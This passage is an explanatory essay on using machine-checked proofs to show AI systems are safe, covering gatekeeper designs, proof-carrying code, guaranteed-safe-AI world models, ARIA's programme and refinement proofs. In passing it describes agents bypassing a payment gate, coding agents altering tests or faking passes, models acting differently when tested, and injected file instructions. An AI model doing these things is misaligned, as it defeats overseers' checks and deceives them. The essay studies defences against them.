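# Machine-checked proofs as evidence that an AI system is safe

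## How a machine-checked proof can support a claim of safety

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument detailed enough for a computer program to confirm every step. Mathematicians use such proofs for arguments too long or intricate to trust to a human referee. In formal verification, engineers use them to show that software or hardware does what its designers intend. They have verified compilers, cryptographic libraries and the core of an operating system this way. In the 2020s, some AI researchers began to argue that such proofs could also serve as evidence that an AI system is safe.

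Machine-checked proofs are appealing because people understand so little about how AI systems work. A large AI model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can read those numbers and say what the model will do next. To get around this, somebody first finds a precise statement whose truth would support the claim that the system is safe. A person or an AI then produces a proof of that statement that a computer accepts. If both steps succeed, people can rely on the statement without understanding the network or trusting whoever wrote the proof.

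The resulting argument has three parts: a formal statement about a described system, a proof of that statement, and bridging assumptions, meaning whatever must be true of the real system and its surroundings for the statement to bear on anyone's safety. The step of finding the statement has to supply both the statement and the bridging assumptions, because choosing a statement whose truth "would support" a safety claim already assumes that the description fits the real system. The step of producing a proof supplies only the proof, and no proof checker tests whether the description fits.

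### The basic terms

A proof checker can't work with the sentence "The assistant will not overspend" because it leaves open what counts as spending, over what period, and whether a refund resets the count. A formal statement is a claim in a logical language precise enough for a computer to check a proof of it, so whoever writes one has to settle these questions. A formal statement of what a system must or must not do is called a specification.

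People write statements and proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. Most of the program is there for convenience, including libraries of earlier results, an editor, and search procedures that fill in tedious steps. A small part called the kernel checks each step of the finished proof against the axioms and rules of a fixed logic. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which describes a Lean proof about a cryptographic system, points out that the kernel rejects an invalid proof even if faulty automation elsewhere in the program produced it. Lean's kernel is small enough that outsiders can write their own version and use it to re-check other people's proofs. An online guide, *What is the kernel?*, says that writing one takes more than an afternoon but is well within an amateur's reach.

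The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checked proof to establish the intended claim. Besides the kernel, it includes the definitions used in the statement and the hardware that runs the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out a strict procedure for checking proofs that may come from a hostile source. It also lists what a user who follows the procedure must still assume, including that Lean's logic is sound, that the isolated environment used to build the proof is secure, that no bug is common to all the checkers, and that the theorem statement contains no human error.

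A safety case, a term from safety engineering, is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) repeats this standard definition. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for what is now the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues divide a safety case into a precise claim of what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. They admit that nobody yet knows how to write a complete and correct safety case for the most capable AI systems, and they list how to specify the top-level claim as an open problem. Developers have started using safety cases anyway. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's new processes. A checked proof would be one item of evidence in a safety case. The bridging assumptions would be part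 of the surrounding argument and would need evidence of their own.

### A purchasing agent with a budget of 100

An office lets an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself) buy its supplies. The agent may propose any payment, to anyone, any number of times. A short program between the agent and the bank keeps a running total of the payments made, starting at 0. If adding a proposed payment to the total gives at most 100, the program pays and stores the sum as the new total. Otherwise it refuses the payment and leaves the total unchanged.

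In Lean, a description of the program and its specification, without the proof, take up four lines:

```lean
def step (total amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  if total + amount ≤ 100 then total + amount else total

theorem within_budget (proposals : List Nat) :
    proposals.foldl step 0 ≤ 100
```

`Nat` is the type of whole numbers from 0 up, so payments can't be negative. `foldl step 0` starts at 0 and applies `step` to each proposal in turn. The theorem means that for every list of proposals, the final total is at most 100. At any moment while the program is running, the proposals so far form such a list, so the theorem covers every moment.

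The proof is by induction. It shows that the claim holds at the start and that no single proposal can make it false. T₀ is the total at the start, and Tₙ is the total after n proposals.

- At the start, T₀ = 0, and 0 ≤ 100.
- Suppose Tₙ ≤ 100, and the agent proposes an amount a. If Tₙ + a ≤ 100, the program pays, and Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + a, which is at most 100 because the program has just tested for that. If Tₙ + a > 100, the program refuses, and Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ, which is at most 100 by supposition.

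So Tₙ ≤ 100 for every n. If the agent proposes 60, 50, 40 and 1, the program pays 60, refuses 50 (the sum would be 110), pays 40, and refuses 1.

The proof represents the agent only by the symbol a. It assumes nothing about the agent's training, intelligence or intentions, so the result would be the same if the agent were a random number generator or a thief.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proves a theorem of the same form in a much richer setting. In the running example, a travel agency's AI agent books a family's trip under a contract. The contract caps spending commitments at 2,000 euros including fees, lets the passport go only to the designated consulate, and allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Every action passes through a program called the Airlock. The proof uses induction over operations to show that, whatever requests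 the agent sends, each operation starts in a state that satisfies the contract and passes only through states that satisfy it.

In the office example, somebody proves once that a fixed rule is safe. In the travel example, the agent must attach a new proof to each action showing that it complies with the contract, and the Airlock performs the action only if the proof passes the check. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that the author of a fixed rule must foresee every situation in which a permitted action could cause harm. This is trivial for a spending cap but much harder for the steering and brakes of a self-driving car, which is their own example. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a related design in which a language model also proposes each action and a small deterministic program permits or blocks it.

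### What the proof leaves open

The office has proved a fact about a number in four lines of Lean. To get from there to the fact it wants about money, it has to make assumptions. Ciliberto and colleagues have names for the main ones, and these fit the office's case well enough.

| Assumption | What has to be true | How it could fail in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The description allows for every change that the real records can go through | The real program stores totals as 64-bit numbers, and a huge proposal makes the sum wrap round to a small one |
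| Fidelity | The records stay a valid description of the world | The bank adds a fee of 3 to each payment, and the total leaves it out |
| Adequacy | Any world that fits compliant records is safe in the sense people meant | The agent spends 90, well within budget, on something dangerous |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the program | The agent finds the company's card number in an email and pays on a website |

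Suppose the stored total is 60 and the agent proposes a payment of 2⁶⁴ − 50. On a 64-bit machine, sums wrap round at 2⁶⁴, so the new total comes to 10, the test passes, and the program sends the payment. The theorem is still true because the stored total never exceeds 100, but the money is gone. The Lean version doesn't have this flaw because `Nat` has no largest number, which also makes it a bad description of that machine.

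A more ordinary failure can also occur if two copies of the program run at once, since both can read a total of 0 and both can approve 60. Ciliberto and colleagues rule this out by also assuming that operations run one after another, as their algorithm specifies.

This also holds beyond toy examples. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) separates the derivation, which Lean's kernel checks, from the claim that the result applies to a deployed system, which rests on explicit assumptions. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) carries a specification down to a chip design, but Lean's kernel checks only the steps from the specification to the first design files. Other kinds of automatic checker cover later steps, because no general tool existed for bringing hardware designs in the language of those files into Lean. Ciliberto and colleagues remark that even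 when a proof shows that a system matches someone's description of it, the proof can't show that the description matches reality.

The exchange is still often worthwhile. None of the assumptions in the table depends on the agent's goals, so people can justify them once and reuse the justification for a different agent. An accountant can check whether the bank adds fees, but nobody can currently determine whether a neural network will ever try to overspend.

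The assumption of isolation gets harder to defend as agents improve. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone (running a model in a closed-off environment) to contain highly capable models. A budget proof that assumes isolation can support a safety claim only about as well as the sandbox enforces that isolation.

### Why nobody has to understand the model

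The office's theorem is strong mainly because it begins "for every list of proposals". It covers infinitely many lists, including any that a careful, broken or malicious agent will produce, so nobody has to predict which kind of agent the office has bought.

The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof either, because the kernel takes only a statement and a proof as input. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro use this to propose that people could require even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. People could validate the proof whether or not the AI shares human aims. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes a project that works this way in practice. No human reviews any proof, and reviewers confirm only that the proof passed the check and that the statement is the intended one.

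A proof usually arrives as a file, and a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. A hostile author could use these programs to change what the theorem on the screen appears to mean. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in its "malicious" category for this reason. For high-risk cases, including unaligned AI, it recommends that people write the theorem statement themselves in a trusted environment. A separate tool then confirms that the submitted proof proves that same statement, and checks it with several independently written kernels in case one has a fault.

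Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares checking to confirming that something is a needle, and finding to hunting for the needle in a haystack. He also mentions that a proof checker for Metamath, a very simple proof language, takes only 350 lines of Python. A checker goes through the steps of a given proof, but a program looking for a proof has to search. For a logic as expressive as Lean's, no program can always tell whether a given statement has a proof, which follows from results of Church and Turing in 1936. The size of the gap in a particular case has to be measured, and a long enough proof is slow to check. But the gap means that an untrusted system can do the hard work of finding a proof, while the program we trust only has to check it.

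### Proof-carrying code

This division of labour goes back to a 1990s problem unrelated to AI. Developers wanted their applications to run small programs, called packet filters, inside the core of the operating system to pick out the network traffic each application needed. (Engineers also call that core a kernel, but it is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) A faulty or hostile filter could corrupt the whole machine. One popular remedy was to restrict the language filters could be written in and check every memory access as they ran, which made them slower.

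Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, and then Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), worked out an alternative:

1. The operating system's designer publishes a safety policy, for instance which memory addresses a filter may read and which it may write.
2. The filter's author runs a fixed procedure that turns the machine code into a logical formula. If the formula is true, every read and write obeys the policy. The author then proves the formula.
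3. The author sends the code and the proof together.
4. The operating system computes the formula again from the code it received, checks that the proof establishes that formula, and runs the code at full speed with no further checks.

Recomputing the formula in the last step protects against tampering. If somebody alters the code on the way, the formula usually changes and the old proof no longer proves it. If the old proof still proves the recomputed formula, the altered code also obeys the policy.

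Necula and Lee's description of the processor also dealt with the wrap-round problem by defining addition modulo 2⁶⁴, as the hardware does. Validating a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and had to be done only once. Necula reported that the filters ran about ten times faster than equivalents in the standard interpreted language.

The difficulty was in finding the proofs. Necula and Lee generated theirs automatically, but their packet filters were short and had no loops, and they named automating proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use. It remained an obstacle for decades. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 post from the formal methods company Galois, attributes the field's most impressive results to "years of very tedious work by very clever people". Its author had just directed an AI coding agent, Claude Code, through half of a formalisation of an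 old research paper. The agent could complete many complex proof steps, but the author thought the work had probably taken longer than it would have by hand.

Less than a year later, in the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave the model GPT-5.4 a set of 423 Lean specifications and asked it to write code for each one, with a proof that the code meets the specification. With 50 model calls per task and a search tool for Lean's mathematical library, it solved 95.0% of them. Yao concluded that the field needs harder benchmarks. If finding proofs becomes this easy, the obstacle that held back proof-carrying code mostly goes away, leaving the other step, choosing what to prove.

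Applying the idea to AI requires proofs about an agent's actions rather than its program. Necula's proofs are about a program's instructions, so whoever writes one has to know those instructions and reason about them. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) notes that this rules out treating the program as a black box, and suggests attaching a certificate to each action an agent proposes, however the agent was built. Proof-Carrying Contracts takes the same approach. A neural network's "instructions" are billions of numbers, so it is much easier to prove something about an action than about the network that chose it.

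### People check the question

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues that when machines write and check proofs, the verifier should check the answer and a human should check the question. The essay starts from a worry in Miranda's lab that AI models write text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim it, trust it and move on. Miranda replies that in mathematics, a theorem takes far less reading than its proof. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages that most people could never audit, but the theorem itself fits on one line. Once somebody has written both in Lean, the kernel checks the proof, and a person only has to confirm that the line in Lean expresses the theorem they had in mind.

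Miranda presents this as a form of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully follow. A person still has to understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, and Miranda grants that "a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all". Miranda also suggests that most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be expressed in formal language. The essay gives little support for this beyond remarking that probability theory is flexible, but the case for checking questions doesn't depend on it.

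Fermat's Last Theorem is an easy example, though, because its statement uses whole numbers, addition and powers, which every reader already knows. A statement about an AI system needs its own definitions, and these can be longer than the proofs. In the formalisation that Galois described, definitions made up more than 60% of the Lean code, and the author thought that auditing all of it carefully would be very arduous.

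At the other extreme, the statement describes the network itself. Jan Leike's 2022 essay *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* sketches the same two steps for a whole AI model: a formal theory in which "this system is fully aligned" becomes a theorem, and then a proof of it. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Leike estimated that the theorem alone would take up 175 gigabytes or more. No one will check a statement that long by reading it. The purchasing program avoids this problem because its four lines leave the network out. How much Miranda's division of labour helps therefore depends heavily on which system the statement describes.

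Most of the evidence about AI systems today comes from tests, which check only some cases. A million trial runs of the purchasing program would leave infinitely many lists of proposals untried, whereas the proof covers them all. AI models also make tests harder to rely on. Yao describes coding agents that alter the tests or pretend to have passed them. According to an OpenAI article that the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна summarised in *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (December 2026), fixed tests cover only known risks, and more capable models notice the signs of an artificial test and change their behaviour. Such a change does not invalidate a proof that already allows for every proposal the agent could make. But a test runs the real system, so one trial purchase with a live card would reveal the bank's fee of 3, which no proof about `total` can reveal.

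## The view that an AI's effects should be proved safe in a model of the world

The office's theorem leaves out the bank, and some researchers want proofs that cover such things. They would write a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings, and prove that the effects stay within acceptable limits. For the office, the theorem could be about the money left in the account, or about whether anything the agent buys can hurt somebody.

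Proving that an AI's effects are safe in a model of the world requires far more than proving that it stays within a spending cap. Supporters of this approach know that, but they think there will be no safer choice once AI is capable enough.

### What intelligence can't get around

*Provably safe systems* bases its argument on the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. A superhuman AI might talk a guard into opening a door, but it can't write a valid proof that 7 is even. So if a dangerous machine acts only on a checked proof of safety, even a superhuman AI can't get an unsafe action approved, as long as the checker works and the specification captures what "unsafe" means.

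Tegmark and Omohundro propose putting secure hardware inside physical devices such as drones and DNA synthesisers. The hardware would check each proposed action against a formal specification, and the device would do nothing until the check passed. They call this a provable contract. If sensors detected tampering, the device would erase its cryptographic keys. Further contracts would control who may change the rules, for instance by setting a voting procedure.

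Their main example is a terrorist group that wants to spread an engineered virus over a city. The group needs an AI to design the virus, chips to run the AI, a laboratory machine to make the DNA, and drones. Each of these could require a proof of safety, so the attackers would have to defeat several independent checks. Tegmark and Omohundro would introduce such checks first for nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then for AI chips and the factories that make them.

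They also argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. Computers have finitely many states. So if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful adversary may find.

For a finite machine the conclusion is correct, and it doesn't depend on Gödel. In principle, somebody could list every state the machine can reach. If all of them are safe, the list is a proof; otherwise, the machine has a flaw. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so the only proof may be far too long to write down. Engineers who fail to find a proof can't tell whether their system has a flaw or merely lacks a short proof, and an existing flaw may be just as hard for an attacker to find. The argument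 gives a good reason to want proofs against a clever adversary, but it doesn't show that every system without one will be successfully attacked.

### Why testing and alignment training are not enough

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) grouped several proposals of this kind under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. They want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to bear the burden of proof, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do, and to meet it by establishing an upper limit on the probability of harm.

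Testing alone can't supply that number, they argue, because testers can miss failures. OpenAI had people evaluate ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got around its safety measures within a day. Somebody could also give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

Even a record with no failures is weaker evidence than it seems. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help, from which one might conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That conclusion is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of finishing its first million without one. At 95% confidence, the record only rules out rates above about three failures per million miles. The inference also assumes that driving conditions stay the same,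 but human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them.

This assumption is weakest for highly autonomous AI. Widespread use of powerful AI will create situations that no test included. And if a system behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, more tests of the same sort will produce more good results without showing how it behaves the rest of the time.

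Alignment training adjusts a model's behaviour to fit human preferences better. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a theoretical result that any training that makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it leaves a model open to adversarial prompts. Alignment training also doesn't stop people who download a model from retraining it for their own ends. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a system trained on human approval may learn to seize control of the approval signal instead of doing what people want. A proof about a system's effects, like the budget proof, does not depend on how the system was trained.

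Proponents of this view cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a better theory of structures, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports having a theory, though bridges are also easier to theorise about than an AI's effects on the world.

### World model, specification and verifier

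Dalrymple and colleagues build the guarantee from three parts. The world model predicts what may happen after each action. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the AI system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The specification depends on the world model because most harms occur outside the AI system. Without a world model, people can only verify relations between a system's inputs and outputs, such as "never recommend more than 4 grams of this drug". To verify that no recommendation injures a patient, they need a model of the patient.

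Each part comes in stronger and weaker forms, and the paper grades them by how much safety they would give if they worked. The numbers in different columns aren't comparable.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The verdicts of a pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
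| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physics | Logic at the top level, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
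| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Rules that AI writes in parts, with people auditing every part | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | A complete encoding of everything people might want | Level 6 plus a targeted search for failures |
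| 8 | – | – | Level 7 plus a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be 0 |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, which a computer can check.

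The difficulty varies widely across the paper's eight examples. For an AI that translates programs from C to Rust, the world model contains only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. For an AI that diagnoses disease, it contains a model of the human body. Another example is an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate. Success with the first would be little evidence that the other two could succeed.

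If people write the specification for the whole system, they can avoid having to define some hard concepts. For example, nobody has a formal definition of "correctly recognises a pedestrian", but engineers can define a collision. A proof can then cover the whole car, including its brakes and backup controller, without anyone having to define what each camera image shows.

People are harder to model than cars. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours, without giving each a probability. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. This keeps the model readable, but a large set makes almost every action look dangerous. For example, if any pedestrian may step into the road at any moment, a car would have to drive very slowly to be proved safe.

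They also answer the worry that the world is too complicated to model. Their first reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty. Their second is that an AI could only carry out a complicated, dangerous plan if the world were fairly predictable, in which case an accurate enough model must be possible. Their third is that every strategy for making AI safe rests on some beliefs about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down.

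The second reply is the weakest. A safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try, so its model must be accurate over a much wider range than an attacker's model, which only has to yield one plan that works. The proof's model should also be readable, which the attacker's need not be. Critics support this objection with examples from physics and biology.

### The form of the guarantee

Write W for the world model, P for the policy (the rule by which the AI system chooses actions), and S for the specification. The guarantee is:

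Pr[P violates S in W] ≤ ε

This means that if the world behaves as W describes and the system follows P, the probability of a violation is at most ε. When ε is 0, this becomes an ordinary theorem that violations can't happen.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a policy turns the history of observations and actions into a choice of next action. A world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Because it returns a set, the model can represent a probability as somewhere between 10% and 15% when nobody knows the exact figure. A specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

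A specification can also compare two courses of events. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives the example of limiting the probability that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

### A reservoir with three states

Suppose an AI system controls the gate of a reservoir and sets it once an hour. The level is Normal, High or Overflow, and W gives these chances for the next hour:

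| Level now | Gate | Normal | High | Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Open or shut | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| High | Open | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| High | Shut | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The specification S forbids an overflow within three hours, and the operator accepts ε = 0.005, or 0.5%. Policy P opens the gate whenever the level is High. Starting from Normal, an overflow can happen in two ways:

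- Normal, High, Overflow: 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0010
- Normal, Normal, High, Overflow: 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0009

The total is 0.0019, so P meets the limit. A policy that keeps the gate shut to save water has a risk of 0.044, nearly nine times the limit.

A gatekeeper can use the same calculation without knowing the policy, and, as with the purchasing program, nobody has to understand the AI. The gatekeeper only has to stop the AI from shutting the gate when the level is High. With that restriction, the risk is 0.0019 for every possible controller, including a malicious one, because the gate's position makes no difference when the level is Normal.

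For longer periods, a verifier works backwards one hour at a time. Let f(k, s) be the probability of an overflow within k hours from level s. It equals 1 if s is Overflow, and 0 if k is 0 and s is any other level. Otherwise it is the average of f(k − 1, s′) over the next levels s′, weighted by their probabilities in W. Over 24 hours, the probability of an overflow is about 2% for P, which exceeds the limit.

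Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system run for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This makes each proof easier and lets people update the world model, W, between runs. The risks still add up, so eight three-hour runs in a row carry a day's risk.

### When the model may be wrong

The reservoir's operator estimated 0.10 and 0.01 from past records, and the true values may be higher. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a property proved with certainty in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ over n steps. With e = 0.01, this bound is 97% over three steps and practically zero over a year of hourly steps. To keep the bound at 99% for a year, e has to be below about one in 870,000.

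A more informative method puts a range on each number. Suppose the chance of the level rising could be as high as 0.15, and the chance of an overflow with the gate open as high as 0.02. The verifier uses the worst values:

0.15 × 0.02 + 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.00555

The controller passed with the best guesses but now fails. The operator can collect more data, build a better gate or accept a larger ε.

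Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, show how to get such ranges from an agent's logs. For each combination of state and action, they let the true probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by a total of at most

β = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2) · R/δ))

Here n is the number of recorded cases used, k the number of possible outcomes, R the number of combinations with uncertain outcomes, and δ the accepted chance that the logs are misleading. The total counts each shift of probability between outcomes twice, once for the outcome that loses it and once for the outcome that gains it.

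In the reservoir, with the gatekeeper in place, k = 2 and R = 2. With δ = 0.05, showing that the probability given as 0.10 is really at most 0.15 takes about 880 recorded hours at Normal. Showing that the one given as 0.01 is at most 0.02 takes about 22,000 hours at High with the gate open. The level is High only about one hour in eleven, so collecting those hours would take about 27 years. A statistical bound designed for rare events would need fewer than a thousand such hours, but the most important data would still come from the rarest situations.

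With confidence at least 1 − δ, the risk is now at most ε for every controller behind the filter. This also assumes that the state includes everything relevant from the past. If saturated ground from last week's rain changes the chances by a total of up to η, the bound over T steps rises by up to Tη/2. For three hours and η = 0.01, that adds up to 1.5 percentage points, which is three times the operator's whole allowance.

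Baheri and Wei tested the method in two simulated environments of their own. On a small grid where they knew the true probabilities, the filter certified a risk of at most 7.2%, and the true worst case was 0.9%. In a simulated file system, they built filters from 4,000 logged episodes in which an agent never did anything harmful. A filter that treated the observed frequencies as exact certified zero risk, but an adversarial controller then caused harm every time. Their filter treated actions missing from the logs as maximally uncertain, and the controller never caused any harm.

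They then put seven controllers, six of them language models, behind that filter and hid malicious instructions in some of the files. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm, while one controller caused harm in 84.7% of its episodes without it. The proofs are ordinary written mathematics, and the assumption about the past is still unproved. Baheri and Wei point out that logs can show this assumption to be false but can't establish that it is true.

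### Bengio's many theories and Russell's uncertain assistant

Bengio would replace the single world model with many competing theories and update the probability of each as evidence comes in. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), he and his colleagues prove a limit on harm that holds even though nobody knows which theory is true. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action:

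true probability of harm ≤ max over i of [P(i | data) × P(harm | i)] / (δ × P(i*))

P(i | data) is the current probability of theory i, P(harm | i) is the probability of harm if theory i is true, and P(i*) is the starting probability of the true theory, i*. The proof first shows that the chance of the true theory's probability ever falling below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never falls that low, P(i* | data) divided by δ × P(i*) is at least 1, so multiplying the true risk by that ratio can't make it smaller. Since nobody knows which theory is i*, the last step takes the largest value over all theories.

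Suppose a reservoir's drain is either clear or blocked. A proposed action has a 0.1% chance of causing an overflow if the drain is clear and a 20% chance if it is blocked. Each theory starts with a probability of one half, and δ is 0.1. After some evidence, the probability that the drain is blocked falls to 5%. The average predicted risk is then 1.1%, but the bound is (0.05 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.5) = 20%, so a cautious gatekeeper refuses the action. If the probability of a blocked drain falls to 0.5%, the bound drops to 2%.

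This caution makes the system refuse more actions, and it works only if the true theory is on the list. Exact updating also usually requires too much computation to be practical. Dalrymple and colleagues propose approximating it with neural networks that get closer to the right answer with more computation, but this doesn't guarantee a sound limit when the system has to make a decision.

Russell's proposal concerns the specification. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which he developed with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, a person and an AI play a game in which they share a goal that only the person knows. The AI's best strategy includes learning from the person and accepting correction. The theorem to prove would be that the AI's policy benefits the person. The proof would need a model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that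 methods for learning goals from behaviour are often very sensitive to errors in that model. Russell has also argued for proof-carrying code, according to Tegmark and Omohundro.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to turn the view into working technology through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme whose first director was Dalrymple. His 2024 thesis describes a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent act only within verified limits. AI systems would help people write the world model and specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easier to verify.

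Dalrymple hoped for a demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing an electricity grid. He also wanted to give rival developers a reason to cooperate. He thought they would have one if researchers came to agree that this approach could make superhuman AI safe within 15 years and, in the meantime, yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

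| Technical area in 2024 | What it was for | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | A language and platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates | ARIA expanded it and renamed it Tooling |
| Machine learning | AI that helps build world models, and controllers with verified limits on risk | ARIA cancelled it in 2025, along with a planned £18 million award |
| Applications | Gatekeepers in real use, for example in energy or clinical trials | ARIA redirected it to cybersecurity in 2026 |

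The machine learning area ended abruptly. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team, because he now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities he had planned to fund. The agency's technology chief responded by suggesting that they stop it immediately.

ARIA had wanted to show that gatekeepers were a much safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat access. The applications changed because rapid progress, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from being openly available. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now aims to make society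 more resilient by giving AI agents better tools for modelling and verification.

World models remain part of the tooling. The revised thesis still calls for specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and for models that combine software, physical processes and neural networks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, and their teams are to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages involved. Ammann expects the programme to finish at the end of 2027.

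Work in real domains is at an earlier stage. A team called SAILS interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The possible gain in electricity is large, because AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at over £3 billion a year. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* project has produced a method for coordinating large numbers of devices such as batteries and heat pumps, and has shown that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid by adjusting their power use. The project's published summary gives no proved limit on the risk of either approach, and ARIA's pages report no real-world controller with such a limit.

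By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme was inviting teams, through its web page, to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks what they build. The programme dropped its original plan because AI advanced faster than expected, so the change is not evidence that the plan would have failed. But the programme has not yet shown that a controller with a proved limit on harm can run part of a grid or a supply chain better than the cautious methods operators use now.

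## The view that the software around the model is what to prove

When ARIA turned to security-critical software, its programme moved close to a more modest view, which needs no model of the world. On this view, people prove things about the ordinary programs that the AI model runs on and acts through, and leave the model itself unexplained. These programs include the framework that turns the model's output into actions, the operating system underneath, the compiler that built both, and the cryptographic library that protects their secrets.

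Engineers already know how to reason about such programs, because each instruction in a program has a definite meaning. They have also long added safeguards that work whatever the main system does. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control is lost. Similarly, a relief valve opens at a set pressure, whatever caused the rise.

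A proof about the software around the model supports a narrower claim than that the whole system is safe. For example, a proof about the software that drives a reservoir's gate can cover every command that reaches the gate, but people still have to judge which commands would cause a flood.

### How a refinement proof works

Real programs are full of detail that has little to do with safety, so engineers often write a short abstract description of what a program may do and prove that the description is safe. Then they write a refinement proof, which shows that the program never does anything the description doesn't allow.

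Suppose an agent tidies a shared drive and may delete at most three files. The abstract description includes a number d, the count of deletions so far, which starts at 0. If the agent requests a deletion while d is below 3, the description allows two outcomes. Either the file is deleted and d rises by 1, or the request fails and d stays the same. Once d is 3, the description allows only a refusal, so d never exceeds 3.

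The programmer finds it easier to store the number of deletions left in a single byte c that starts at 3. If c isn't 0, the program deletes the file and subtracts 1 from c. If c is 0, it refuses. To connect c to d, the number of files deleted so far, somebody has to find a relation between them that always holds, which here is d + c = 3.

- At the start, d = 0 and c = 3, so the relation holds.
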